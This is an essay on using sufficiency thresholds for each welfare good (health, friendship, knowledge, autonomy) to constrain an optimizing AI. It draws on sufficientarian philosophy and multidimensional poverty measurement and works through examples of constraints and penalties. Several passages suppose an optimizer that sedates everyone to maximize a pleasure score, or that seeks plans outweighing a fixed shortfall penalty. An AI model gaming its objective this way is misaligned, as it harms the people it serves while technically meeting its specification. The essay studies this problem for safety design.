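# Requiring a minimum of every welfare good: sufficiency thresholds as constraints on an optimizing AI

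## What does it mean to require enough of every welfare good?

A sufficiency threshold is the amount of a good that counts as enough. Governments routinely use such thresholds, for example in poverty lines and school-leaving standards, and philosophers have argued since the late 1980s over whether they have any moral importance of their own. One proposal for keeping a powerful AI system from doing harm is to use these thresholds to limit how the system pursues its goal. It may pursue whatever goal its designers chose, but only through plans that leave every person with at least a set amount of each good that makes a life go well.

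The proposal addresses a worry about AI systems that pursue a single measure. Suppose engineers give a very capable system the job of making people as happy as possible, and measure happiness by how pleasant people's experience is from moment to moment. Better hospitals and a shorter working week would raise the score somewhat, after years of delay. A drug that keeps everyone in a pleasant, permanent half-sleep, with machines to feed them, would raise it much further and more reliably. A system that considers only the score would therefore choose the drug. Hardly anyone wants that future, presumably including the engineers, but the system would be working correctly, since it chose the plan that does best by the measure they gave it.

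An optimizer is a system that searches for the plan that scores highest on a stated objective, which in this example is pleasant experience. The engineers could add friendship and knowledge to the objective, each with a weight, but this helps only if they get the weights right, because enough extra pleasure can still make up for having no friends at all. They could instead use a constraint, which is a condition that a plan must satisfy before its score counts. Someone looking for the fastest delivery route, for example, rules out every route across a crowded playground before comparing times.

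The threshold proposal requires each person to reach the threshold for each good. The list of thresholds, one per good, is the threshold vector. Suppose health, friendship, knowledge, autonomy and enjoyment are measured on made-up scales from 0 to 100, with a threshold vector of (50, 50, 40, 60, 30). A well-tended sedated person might be at (70, 0, 0, 0, 99). This person meets the thresholds for health and enjoyment but misses the other three, and missing just one would be enough to rule out the plan, whatever its score. With five goods and a thousand people, there are five thousand separate conditions, and a high average doesn't make up for failing any of them.

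### The goods behind the thresholds

Theories of welfare, or what makes a life good for the person living it, fall into three broad families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain contribute to welfare. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that several distinct goods make a life go well, typically including health, friendship, knowledge and autonomy, and that these are good for people whether or not they want them. Each item on such a list is a welfare good.

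A hedonist has little basis for objecting to sedation if the pleasure is real. A desire theorist can object that almost nobody wants it, though a capable enough system might change what people want before sedating them. An objective-list theorist can object that the sedated have one good in abundance and lack most of the others. The threshold proposal therefore fits best with an objective list, which supplies the goods that need thresholds. Someone who doubts the objective-list theory could still accept the thresholds as insurance, on the ground that nobody should stake everyone's life on a single account of welfare.

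For each good, we must choose whether to require that people have it or only that they be able to have it. In *Creating Capabilities*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) sets thresholds on ability. She calls a real opportunity to do or be something a capability, and the actual doing or being a functioning. In an example she takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a starving person and a fasting person are equally short of food, but only the one who fasts could eat. Nussbaum wants governments to secure the opportunity and let people decide whether to use it. She makes an exception for children, whom the state may compel to attend school, and another for respect. A government that charged a penny for respectful treatment and humiliated people who didn't pay would wrong them, even though they had the option. Other writers who use capabilities go further. Richard Arneson, for instance, has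 defended policies that make people take up healthy habits.

Forced, permanent sedation fails on either reading, because someone who cannot wake up can do nothing else. A person who sleeps through life but could get up on any morning is a more awkward case, because they have the capabilities but use none of them. Nussbaum concedes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if everyone lived that way, but she still makes opportunity the political goal because she values freedom of choice in itself. A designer who follows her has to accept that some people above every threshold will do very little with their capabilities.

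### Sufficientarianism

The moral half of the proposal comes from sufficientarianism, the family of views on which it is especially important that everyone has enough. Its usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. Frankfurt held that what matters is "that each should have enough" and denied that economic equality matters in itself. Once everyone has enough, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". Joseph Raz similarly argued that what troubles us about inequality is really the hunger of the hungry and the suffering of the sick. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, calls Frankfurt's position the doctrine of sufficiency, on which providing enough is the only distributive goal.

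Frankfurt argued that people have enough money when they are content with having no more, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. Few later writers have kept this demanding and rather personal standard unchanged, but they have kept his sense of the word "enough". *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) quotes him as saying that it "pertains to meeting a standard rather than to reaching a limit". A threshold in this sense is a minimum, and it doesn't forbid anyone from having more.

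In a 2007 article that shaped the later debate, Paula Casal separated two claims that Frankfurt had conflated. The positive thesis is that bringing people up to the threshold is especially important, and the negative thesis is that distribution among people above it does not matter. Many egalitarians can accept the positive thesis, so most of the debate has been about the negative one. Shields proposed replacing the negative thesis with the shift thesis, which says that our reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but do not disappear. The two are closer than they seem because, as Shields (2017) points out in *Reply to Critics*, moving from some distributive reasons to none is one kind of shift.

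Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, thinks these theses obscure what the views have in common, and offers a different definition. On this definition, anyone who defends a sufficiency threshold believes that a single scale has at least two ranges, and that benefits in the lower range take priority over benefits in the upper range for non-instrumental reasons. The definition is useful here because it leaves open how strong the priority is and what should happen in the upper range.

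The AI proposal gives the thresholds about as much priority as it could. It rules out any plan that leaves someone below a threshold, however much the plan would gain on the objective. Philosophers call this absolute (or lexical) priority, meaning that no gain above a threshold can outweigh any loss below it. Knight is surprised to find that most sufficientarians accept it, and argues at length that they should not. Shields also rejects it, doubting that there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose relief matters more than every other possible benefit. The proposal therefore adopts the part of sufficientarianism that its critics, and some of its supporters, find hardest to believe. It doesn't need the negative thesis, because the optimizer still has an objective to pursue above the thresholds, and that objective could include a concern for equality.

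In one respect, the proposal asks for less than the philosophers do. Timmer and Knight both reserve the name sufficientarianism for views on which the threshold matters for its own sake. Knight contrasts these views with a case in which people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and any further pills are useful only as decoration. Everyone, including utilitarians, would care about getting people to 100, but only because of the pain. A designer could likewise treat an AI system's thresholds as a safeguard against a badly written objective. It would then matter little if nothing in morality changes at exactly 50 points of friendship. A threshold would be a serious problem if it failed to protect people, or if it made the system do something terrible in order to reach it.

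### One scale or several

So far, "threshold" has referred to two different arrangements. *Tilstrækkelighed og retfærdig fordeling* (Nielsen 2017), a Danish survey of the field, distinguishes them as vertical and horizontal.

A vertical theory has several thresholds on one scale, usually a scale of individual welfare. Robert Huseby defends two: a low one tied to survival and security, and a high one at which a person is reasonably content. Yitzhak Benbaji defends three. The lower the threshold, the more it matters to get people over it. With several thresholds, the top one can be very high without making basic needs any less urgent, and a very high top threshold makes it easier to accept indifference to inequalities above it.

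A horizontal theory sets a threshold on each of several scales. Its defenders think the central goods in a life differ in kind, so no common unit measures them all and each needs its own standard. On Timmer's reading of Nussbaum, each good on her list, such as play or control over one's environment, has its own scale, with a point that divides enough from not enough.

The AI proposal requires the horizontal arrangement, and the sedation example shows why. The sedated person clears every threshold on a scale of pleasant experience, however many there are. A scale of overall welfare does better if it includes the other goods, but a large enough surplus of one can still hide the absence of another. In *Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) imagine a society whose citizens make up for poor health and stunted reasoning with the joy of counting blades of grass. Its total welfare equals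 that of a society where nobody lacks either good.

Another reason Nielsen prefers horizontal theories is that they can explain why discrimination is wrong. Larry Temkin had objected that people can be above any plausible welfare threshold and still suffer an injustice when an employer rejects them for their religion. A sufficientarian who measures only welfare cannot explain this injustice, but one who sets a separate threshold for social standing can treat it as a shortfall like any other, because the rejected applicant is below that threshold. I find this answer more convincing in some cases than in others, since it depends on the right good already being on the list.

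### Nussbaum's ten capabilities and Powers and Faden's six dimensions

The best-known design of this shape is Nussbaum's. A decent political order, she argues, must secure for every citizen an "ample threshold level" of ten central capabilities:

- life of a normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which covers freedom of movement and safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
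- emotions, including attachment to other people
- practical reason, the ability to form and examine a plan of life
- affiliation, both living with others and being treated as their equal
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

The requirement applies to each individual, not to families or nations on average, and people who need more help to get above a threshold should receive more. Nussbaum derives the list from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, and she contrasts dignity with satisfaction. The objection to sedation also applies to a real and more ordinary case. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be satisfied without any schooling, Nussbaum remarks, but a society that left them unschooled would still fail them.

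She also treats each item on the list as open to dispute. When asked why play deserves special protection, she begins with women who come home from a job to a second shift of housework and care, and describes how the lack of free time affects their health, friendships and chances of taking part in politics. She then adds that play is part of a worthwhile life apart from its effects. An AI designer would need a similar argument for every entry in the threshold vector.

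The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Madison Powers developed a shorter list for public health. In *Health inequities and social justice*, Faden and Powers (2008) name health, personal security, the capacity for reasoning, social respect, deep personal attachments and a self-determining life, and regard each as independently important. Their later version, as *Mental health and structural injustice* summarises it, replaces reasoning with "knowledge and understanding". That study used the six dimensions to examine the lives of refugees in Nairobi, and treated an insufficient level of any one of them as a sign of possible injustice. *Commercial mHealth Apps and Unjust Value Trade-offs* applies the list to health apps and the companies that make them. Sedated people might do well on health and security but would fail on the other four.

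Neither list is quite an objective-list theory of welfare. Nussbaum expressly declines to give a complete account of what is good in life, because she wants people with different religions and philosophies to be able to accept her thresholds. She proposes a minimum for constitutions and leaves everything less central to ordinary politics. An optimizer has no political process for settling the rest unless its designers provide one, so the borrowed design needs additions.

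Requiring enough of every welfare good means setting a level for each one. "Ample" is an acceptable word in a theory of justice, but a computer needs a number or a test, and somebody has to choose it. The requirement also depends on measuring what people have. Nussbaum admits that in practice we mostly infer that people can vote from the fact that they do, although a person may be able to vote and choose not to. Knight sets the threshold at 100 units for the sake of argument and observes that 99 and 100 are almost the same amount of benefit, yet sufficientarians treat the difference between them as very large. An optimizer that enforces the threshold will do the same. Once every person is above every threshold, the system will still be running with its original objective and all its abilities, so the designers must have already decided what it should do next.

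## Why set a threshold for each good and not one for welfare as a whole?

A single threshold for overall welfare would be much simpler than a separate one for each good. The system would need only one number per person, and people could reach it in their own way, some through friends and others through work. Whether a single threshold is enough depends on substitutability, the degree to which more of one good makes up for less of another. If goods substitute freely, separate thresholds are at best pointless, and they may stop people from swapping a good they care little about for one they care about a lot. If goods don't substitute, a person's total can be high despite losses that the other goods can't make up for.

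Nussbaum holds that the central goods in a life have no common unit. Nielsen and Axelsen (2017), in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, build on this and conclude that giving a person more of one central capability can't make up for their lack of another. Providing better food and health care, for example, doesn't entitle a government to curtail people's political rights, discriminate against them or stunt their powers of reasoning. Each central capability therefore needs its own threshold.

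This argument has a gap, because two things can compensate for each other even if they lack a common unit. No unit measures both a friendship and a job, but people move cities for work, see less of their friends, and sometimes reasonably judge that they are better off. The examples support the conclusion better than the point about units does, and they concern what a government may do to people rather than how well those people's lives go. Someone with little schooling and devoted friends may have an excellent life, but a government that had kept them out of school couldn't justify doing so by pointing to the friends. This claim is narrower than Nussbaum's, but it may be enough to support the AI proposal, which also concerns what a system may do to people while pursuing its goal.

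### Goods that people need in nearly equal amounts

Nielsen and Axelsen sort capabilities into three groups by what it would take for everyone to have enough, instead of giving a fixed list.

For capabilities tied to biological and physical needs, such as nourishment, clean air, shelter, health and physical security, enough is an absolute amount. One person's superb health doesn't make another's decent health inadequate, and a life expectancy of 55 is too short however long other people live.

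Capabilities tied to the interests of a social being include voting, free assembly, freedom from discrimination, fair access to markets and a decent social status. These are positional, meaning that the value of what one person has depends on what others have. If a constitution gave every citizen at least one vote but gave the members of one religion ten, everyone would clear a threshold of one vote, but the citizens with a single vote would have little influence and a lower status in law. Nussbaum therefore thinks political, religious and civil liberties are adequate only when they are equal. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly writes that people ranked as inferiors must "bow and scrape before others" to get a hearing. Nielsen and Axelsen conclude that everyone has enough of these capabilities only when they are distributed more or less equally. They still count themselves as sufficientarians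 because they object to the inequality for leaving some people with too little.

Capabilities tied to the interests of an agent fall in between. They include critical reflection, education, work and emotional attachment. An education helps people think for themselves no matter how many others have one, but it does less to help them get a suitable job when other applicants are better qualified. Nielsen and Axelsen call these capabilities quasi-positional.

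The groups also affect one another. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot found that people's standing and autonomy relative to their fellow citizens influence their risk of heart disease, cancer and stroke. He reports that life expectancy rises by a year and a half with every mile along the subway line from central Washington to the Maryland suburbs. This alone doesn't show that status causes the difference, since people along the line differ in many other ways. But if Marmot's wider studies are right, a large enough gap in status can push people below an absolute threshold for health.

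A designer can set a fixed minimum for health, such as 50, but a threshold for political standing has to refer to other people. It could require, for instance, that nobody have much less influence than the average citizen. The system then can't check that threshold one person at a time, because giving one citizen more influence may put another below it.

### Four ways of combining goods

The table below uses a few invented people to show how much the choice of rule matters. It covers three of the goods from the earlier example, with the same thresholds: 50 for health, 50 for friendship and 40 for knowledge. The first rule adds up the three levels, the second multiplies them, and the third uses only the lowest. Each of these three rules needs a cut-off, and the natural choice is the score of someone who is exactly at all three thresholds. The last column applies a threshold to each good.

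| | Health | Friendship | Knowledge | Sum | Product | Lowest good | Thresholds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 50 | 50 | 40 | 140 | 100,000 | 40 | |
| Asha | 52 | 52 | 42 | 146 | 113,568 | 42 | none |
| Bram | 100 | 45 | 45 | 190 | 202,500 | 45 | friendship |
| Carla | 100 | 100 | 20 | 220 | 200,000 | 20 (low) | knowledge |
| Dov | 95 | 95 | 5 | 195 | 45,125 (low) | 5 (low) | knowledge |
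| Ewa | 48 | 48 | 42 | 138 (low) | 96,768 (low) | 42 | health, friendship |

Under the sum, only Ewa counts as badly off. She is two points short on health and two on friendship, while Dov, who knows almost nothing, passes with 55 points to spare. If knowledge counts six times as much as each of the other goods, the cut-off becomes 340. Carla (320) and Dov (220) then fall below it, but Ewa (348) does not. No set of positive weights puts both Bram and Carla below the cut-off. Bram is below the threshold for friendship and slightly above the one for knowledge, so he falls below the cut-off only if friendship weighs more than knowledge. Carla is above the threshold for friendship and below the one for knowledge, so she falls below the cut-off only if knowledge weighs more than two and a half times as much as friendship.

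The product penalizes very low levels more heavily. One extra point of knowledge would raise Dov's score by a fifth, while the same increase would take 19 extra points of health, more than the scale has left. So Dov and Ewa both fail under this rule. But it still lets one good substitute for another, so Carla passes easily with half the required knowledge. On a scale that ends at 100, other goods can compensate for any level of 10 or more.

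The lowest-good rule allows no substitution, and it identifies Carla and Dov as badly off. But it applies one line to every good. Bram's 45 for friendship clears a line of 40 but misses the friendship threshold, and raising the line to 50 would count Asha as badly off, although she has enough of everything. Measuring each good as a share of its own threshold fixes this. Bram's friendship becomes 0.9, and a person's lowest share falls below 1 exactly when they miss a threshold, so the rule identifies the same people as badly off as the last column does. However, a system told to maximize the lowest share has a reason to keep raising it forever, whereas a threshold requires nothing beyond 1. For a designer who wants a compromise, *Coherent Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Gupta and Giraud, 2017) describes a family of poverty indices that ranges from the geometric mean, a form of the product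 rule, to the lowest-good rule.

Under separate thresholds, Bram, Carla, Dov and Ewa all count as badly off. So does anyone who counts as badly off under the other three rules, because a person who reaches every threshold scores at least the cut-off on any rule that never lowers a score for having more of a good. The drawback is that separate thresholds can be too strict. Many people would hesitate to call Bram badly off, since he is in perfect health, knows enough, and is five points short of the threshold for friendship.

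Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, give a formal condition under which the strict rule is the right one. They study rankings that compare outcomes by how many people have a bundle of goods that counts as "enough". Under their condition, if taking some of one good from a person makes society worse off, no amount of another good for that person fully repairs the loss. Suppose that 90 health with 50 friendship is enough, and so is 50 health with 90 friendship. Then 50 of each must also be enough. If it weren't, cutting a person's health from 90 to 50 while their friendship stayed at 50 would make society worse off, and raising their friendship to 90 would fully repair the loss, which the condition forbids. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of sufficient bundles leaves one minimum for each good, apart from some technical exceptions and goods that need no minimum.

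The condition is more reasonable for some goods than for others. Chambers and Ye remark that it makes sense for food and clean water, and less sense for broccoli and cauliflower. This affects how finely a designer should divide the list. If friendship and family have separate thresholds, a man with five devoted siblings and no friends outside his family falls short, which seems silly. It would be better to put all close relationships under one threshold and keep separate thresholds for goods that can't replace one another.

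### Counting the goods that people lack

Economists who measure poverty face the same choice. The widely used method in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) sets a cut-off for each good, below which a person has too little of it. A second cut-off, *k*, is the number of goods a person must have too little of to count as poor. If *k* = 1, falling short on any one good is enough, which is the strict rule the AI proposal adopts. If *k* equals the number of goods, a person counts as poor only if they fall short on every one.

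In the table above, Bram, Carla and Dov each miss one threshold and Ewa misses two. At *k* = 1 four of the five people count as poor, at *k* = 2 only Ewa does, and at *k* = 3 nobody does. Having more of a good that a person already has enough of makes no difference. Carla could double her friendships and still miss one threshold, so the method assumes that goods don't substitute for one another, at least in deciding who lacks what.

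It is odd that *k* = 2 picks out Ewa, who narrowly misses two thresholds, and ignores Dov, who has almost none of one good. Counting ignores how far short people fall. Alkire and Foster therefore offer three ways of adding up the misses of everyone who counts as poor, each of which divides by the largest total possible:

- The adjusted headcount counts each miss as 1. At *k* = 1 the table has 5 misses out of a possible 15, which gives 0.33.
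- The adjusted poverty gap counts each miss by its shortfall as a share of the threshold. Dov's miss counts as 35/40, or 0.875, and each of Ewa's as 2/50, or 0.04. The total divided by 15 is 0.10.
- A third measure squares those shares, which gives the largest shortfalls most of the weight. Dov alone then accounts for about three quarters of the total.

None of these helps Dov at *k* = 2, however, because the method drops the shortfalls of anyone who doesn't count as poor. The first measure has a practical advantage over the others because it uses only whether people are above or below each line. It therefore works with answers such as "fair" or "poor" health, where the distance between two answers has no meaning.

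Alkire and Foster tried the method on a 2000 survey of 19,752 Indonesian adults. They used three cut-offs: household spending of 150,000 rupiah, a body mass index of 18.5 and six years of schooling. They found that 30.1% of people fell short on spending, 17.5% on body mass and 36.4% on schooling. More than half (57.7%) fell short on at least one, but only 22.5% fell short on two or more and 3.9% on all three.

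Adding a good can never lower the share of people who miss at least one threshold, and it nearly always raises it. If each threshold excludes 10% of people and the shortfalls are independent, then 27% of people miss at least one of three thresholds, 41% miss at least one of five, and 65% miss at least one of ten. Real shortfalls tend to cluster in the same people, which slows the rise. In Indonesia, independent shortfalls would have put 63% of adults below at least one threshold instead of 57.7%, and only 2% below all three instead of 3.9%. Even so, in a study of India cited by Alkire and Foster (2011) in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, 97% of the population lacked at least one of ten goods, and 0.1% lacked all ten.

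Alkire and Foster generally prefer a value of *k* somewhere in the middle, partly because a rule that selects 97% of the country is little help to an official who wants to direct aid to the poorest, and partly because lacking a single good may be a sign of something other than poverty. An AI designer has a different purpose, since the thresholds are there to protect everyone and nobody has to be left out to save money. But the Indian figure suggests that a system with ten thresholds could begin work in a world where nearly everyone is below at least one of them, and what it should do then is a separate and difficult question.

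Alkire and Foster also say that the strict rule, *k* = 1, would be justified if each miss meant a terrible abuse of human rights and the data were highly reliable. Reliability matters because, with ten goods and a 2% chance of wrongly recording a miss on each, the strict rule would misclassify about 18% of the people who in fact have enough of everything. Alkire and Foster add that if people who had six of the goods tended not to value a seventh, that might be a reason to set *k* at 2 or more.

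Some versions of the method give the goods different weights. Alkire and Foster's second Indonesian calculation gives spending a weight of 1.5 and body mass and schooling 0.75 each, and counts a person as poor if the weights of the goods they fall short on add up to at least 1.5. A person is then poor if they fall short on spending, or on both body mass and schooling. Weights of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 with a required total of 1.2 would pick out exactly the same people, although spending would seem to matter three times as much as schooling instead of twice as much. *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* shows that this problem is general, and that the weights are not a reliable guide to how much each good matters. It proposes listing the smallest combinations of shortfalls that make a person poor, which here are "spending" and "body mass and schooling".

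### People who would rather have less of something

The strict rule looks worst when someone is below a threshold by choice. A hermit gives up company and comfort for a life of prayer. A sculptor sees her friends twice a year, sleeps badly and skips meals, and wouldn't swap places with anyone. If the thresholds apply to what people actually have, both fall below at least one, and a system that must get everyone above every threshold will press company on the hermit and regular meals on the sculptor. A single threshold for overall welfare would leave both alone, provided their lives go well by their own standards.

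In *Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen answer that thresholds apply to what people are able to have. A person who freely turns down an opportunity still has it, so there is no shortfall. They add that their ideal rules out forcing anyone to enjoy the goods on the list. The hermit could walk back to the village tomorrow. This seems right about the hermit, and it explains how he differs from an old man whose friends have all died, although the two may have the same score for friendship.

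The reply works less well when using a freedom destroys it. Someone who is fasting can eat tomorrow, but a sculptor who breathes stone dust for thirty years can't undo the damage to her lungs. At some point she is no longer able to be healthy, so she falls below the threshold even if it is set on ability. The system could take away her tools before then, but Axelsen and Nielsen rule out that kind of coercion. It could instead count the opportunity she had at the start, but then anyone who ruins their health at twenty has no claim to help at fifty. Neither option is attractive, and it isn't obvious that a threshold on ability can avoid both.

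Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, offer a different way out. They replace the single threshold vector with a list of minimum bundles, and a person has enough if they have at least as much of every good as any one bundle on the list requires. Nielsen and Axelsen's account is the special case in which the list has one entry. No bundle may be at least as demanding as another in every respect, since it would then add nothing. Basili and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no rule for who has enough must take this form if it meets three conditions, setting aside rules that give everyone the same answer whatever they have. Having more of a good must never turn a yes into a no, the verdict on each person must depend only on what that person has, and the same standard must apply to everyone. (The second condition fits political standing only if the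 measure of a person's standing already takes other people into account.)

Suppose the list contains the usual bundle of 50 health, 50 friendship and 40 knowledge, and a second bundle of 40 health, 20 friendship and 80 knowledge for people absorbed in demanding work. A sculptor at (45, 25, 85) misses two of the usual thresholds but meets the second bundle, so she has enough, while Bram, Carla, Dov and Ewa still don't. Taking the lower of the two requirements for each good gives a floor of 40 health, 20 friendship and 40 knowledge, and nothing makes up for being below it. Above the floor, more of one good can make up for less of another, but only in the ways the list allows. Chambers and Ye's condition would require the floor itself to count as enough, which it doesn't on this list, so a designer who adopts the longer list gives up part of the claim that goods don't substitute for one another.

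Alkire and Foster's middle values of *k* also produce lists of minimum bundles. With three goods and *k* = 2, a person avoids poverty by reaching any two thresholds, so there are three minimum bundles, each requiring none of a different good. The floor for every good is therefore zero. A designer who writes the list by hand can allow some trading between goods and still keep a floor above zero.

Another drawback is that the rule is based on what people have and not on what they want, so a lonely professor at (45, 25, 85) who longs for company counts as having enough, just as the sculptor does. An optimizer would probably make this worse by steering each person towards whichever bundle took the fewest resources to provide, and friendships might well take more than lectures. A designer could prevent this by letting people choose which bundle applies to them, or by requiring that everyone be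 able to reach every bundle on the list. The hermit would need a bundle with almost no friendship in it, and adding one would lower the floor for everybody. Extra bundles therefore suit the sculptor better than the hermit, whom the appeal to opportunity already covers. The definition also allows a bundle of permanent sedation, so a great deal depends on who writes the list. Basili and colleagues also examine ways of choosing the list by vote.

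### Do the cut-offs hide trade-offs?

In 2010 the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, which Alkire led, launched a Multidimensional Poverty Index for more than a hundred countries. Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of research, objected almost at once. The index groups ten indicators into health, education and living standards, and gives each group a third of the weight. Ravallion (2010) argued in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index* that this amounts to adding "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. Child mortality is one of two health indicators, so it carries a sixth of the total weight, while each of the six living-standards indicators carries an eighteenth. A child's death therefore counts as much as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and owning none of a short list of goods such as a radio, a telephone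 or a bicycle, all together. Ravallion doubted that many people would accept this if they noticed it.

He accepted that poverty has many sides, but he wanted researchers to measure consumption and each of the other aspects separately, with the best data for each, and governments to make any trade-offs openly. He argued that market prices, under certain conditions, give economists a principled set of weights for adding up what a household consumes, and that nothing similar exists for an index like this one.

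Alkire and Foster reply that many of the things that matter have no prices, and that existing prices show what goods exchange for, not how much they contribute to a person's welfare. The goods may also answer to distinct needs that people can't freely trade for one another, in which case a price would be misleading. Alkire and Foster agree that the weights are value judgements and think the public should be able to see and dispute them. They also point out that separate measures miss how deprivations overlap. For example, two villages of two people might each have one person without clean water and one without schooling, but these are different people in the first village and the same person in the second. Separate figures for water and schooling would be identical in the two villages, so telling them apart requires looking at each person's goods together. Alkire's *Multidimensional Poverty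 & its Discontents* (2011) presents multidimensional indices as a supplement to single measures, not a replacement.

The example of the villages is a good reason to look at goods person by person, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights, and on that point Ravallion's complaint stands. The strict rule partly avoids the problem, because with *k* = 1 a single miss is enough and no weights are needed. But every threshold then has the same power to rule out a plan, so a dirt floor blocks it as firmly as a child's death, if both are on the list. The trade-offs also reappear when someone sets the levels. Raising the threshold for friendship from 50 to 60 commits the system to spending whatever the extra ten points cost, and that money could have gone to improving people's health beyond its own threshold. If the health threshold is 50, a plan may lower someone's health from 51 to 50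 but not from 50 to 49. These choices imply definite views about what a point of health is worth, even though the design contains no explicit weights.

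## How are thresholds written into what an AI system optimizes?

Engineers can write the threshold proposal as one line of mathematics:

maximize f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for every good i

In this line, x is a plan, f(x) is its score on the objective, gᵢ(x) is the level of good i that the plan produces, and tᵢ is the threshold for that good. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, drop f(x) and require only that a system keep its expected totals inside an acceptable region.

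Economists have worked on problems of this form for decades. Solving one also shows how much better the system could do on its objective if each threshold were slightly lower, so designers can see which trade-offs their thresholds commit them to.

### Dividing 100 units among four goods

Suppose an optimizer has 100 units of resources to divide among one person's pleasure, health, relationships and autonomy, and each unit raises one of these goods by one point. Its objective includes only pleasure, but the person's true welfare is the sum of the square roots of all four levels, so each extra point of a good adds less welfare than the one before.

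Without thresholds, the optimizer puts everything into pleasure, and true welfare is 10. The best possible division is 25 units for each good, which gives a true welfare of 20. The table shows what happens when the designers set the same threshold for health, relationships and autonomy.

| Threshold for each of the three | Pleasure, health, relationships, autonomy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 |
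| 1 | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 19.7 |
| 30 | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 19.6 |
| 33 | 1, 33, 33, 33 | 18.2 |

Thresholds of 20 recover nearly all of the lost welfare, even though the objective is as bad as before. The designers don't need to be very precise, since any whole-number threshold from 15 to 31 gives a welfare of at least 19. Low thresholds recover much less, but requiring even one point of each good is much better than having no threshold.

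The example favors the proposal in some ways. It assumes that the four goods matter equally and that the list is complete. Without the threshold for autonomy, the optimizer would pick (60, 20, 20, 0), worth 16.7. The result also depends on the square roots. If welfare were the plain sum of the four levels, every row would score 100 and the thresholds would not raise welfare.

In each row, health, relationships and autonomy end up exactly at their thresholds. A threshold is binding when the optimizer meets it exactly because going higher would lower its score. At (38, 22, 20, 20), for example, the optimizer moves two units from health to pleasure because this raises the score by two and breaks no condition. For any good that the objective doesn't include, the minimum therefore also becomes the most that anyone gets, although Frankfurt meant "enough" as a standard to reach, not a limit. Designers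 should choose each threshold on the assumption that people will have exactly that much.

A threshold stops binding when maximizing the objective already requires enough of the good. Suppose that ill people enjoy things less, so a unit spent on pleasure yields a full point if health is at least 30 and proportionally less below that, such as half a point at 15. With relationships and autonomy at 20 each, the optimizer has 60 units left for pleasure and health. Spending 40 on pleasure and 20 on health yields under 27 points of pleasure, while spending 30 on each yields 30. The optimizer therefore spends 30 on each, and removing the health threshold would change nothing.

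In the original example, raising the health threshold by one point takes one point from pleasure. Mathematicians call this rate the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, a study of language models discussed below, describes it as the sensitivity of the objective to a change in the threshold. The multiplier is 1 for all three thresholds in this example. It would be 3 for health if a point of health took three units to provide, and it is zero for any threshold that doesn't bind.

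A designer can use the multipliers to see how much raising each threshold by a point reduces pleasure, but not to settle whether a threshold is worth having. The multiplier for health is 1 whether the thresholds start at 5, 20 or 30. But raising the health threshold by a point adds 0.16 to true welfare when they start at 5, adds 0.03 when they start at 20, and subtracts 0.07 when they start at 30.

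Instead of setting thresholds, the designers could write diminishing returns into the objective. With the correct formula, the optimizer would pick 25 of each good. If they mistakenly weighted pleasure three times as heavily as the other goods, it would pick 75 for pleasure and about 8 for each of the rest. That mix is worth 17.3, which is better than the result with thresholds of 5 but worse than the result with thresholds of 20. Thresholds seem the better choice for designers who have a fair idea of what is enough but little idea of how the goods compare.

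### A hard constraint, a penalty or a strict order

The most literal way to build the system is with a hard constraint, where the program deletes every plan that misses a threshold. Thresholds then have absolute priority over gains in other goods. Even if someone invents a drug that turns each unit spent on pleasure into five points, the optimizer still has to leave 20 units for health.

The thresholds can conflict. If health, relationships and autonomy each have a threshold of 40, meeting all three takes 120 units, so every plan fails when only 100 are available. The formula does not rank these failures by how bad they are, and rules out (0, 40, 40, 20) and (100, 0, 0, 0) alike.

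Thresholds are also hard to enforce as strict conditions in machine learning. A programmer can check a delivery route against a list of conditions, but training a language model sets billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text, and nobody can check every response in advance. Researchers therefore mostly use penalties for falling below a threshold.

A penalty subtracts an amount from the score for each point of shortfall. With thresholds of 20 and a penalty of 2 per point, going a point below the health threshold gains one point of pleasure and loses two, so the optimizer picks (40, 20, 20, 20), as it would under a hard constraint. With a penalty of 0.5, it picks (100, 0, 0, 0) despite the deductions. Any penalty above 1 works here, because giving up a point of health gains only one point of pleasure. But the new drug raises that gain to 5, and a penalty of 2 then no longer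 prevents shortfalls. A fixed penalty works only while it exceeds the gain from giving up a point, and a capable optimizer looks for plans that change that gain.

Engineers can let training adjust the penalty instead of guessing it. The usual method gives each threshold a weight, which rises when the system falls short of the threshold and falls when the system exceeds it. A surplus raises the system's score, just as a shortfall lowers it. If this works, the weight settles at the Lagrange multiplier and the system ends up at the threshold.

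Adjusting a good's weight according to its shortfall or surplus doesn't always keep that good at its threshold. Suppose an AI divides 100 units between pleasure and health each round, and health has a threshold of 20. The weight on health starts at 0.3, rises by 0.01 for every unit of shortfall and falls by 0.01 for every unit of surplus. While the weight is below 1, the AI gives all 100 units to pleasure. The shortfall of 20 raises the weight to 0.5, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The AI then gives all 100 units to health, the surplus of 80 lowers the weight to 0.3, and the cycle starts again. Health averages exactly 20 over the five rounds, but it is 0 in four of them and 100 in the other.

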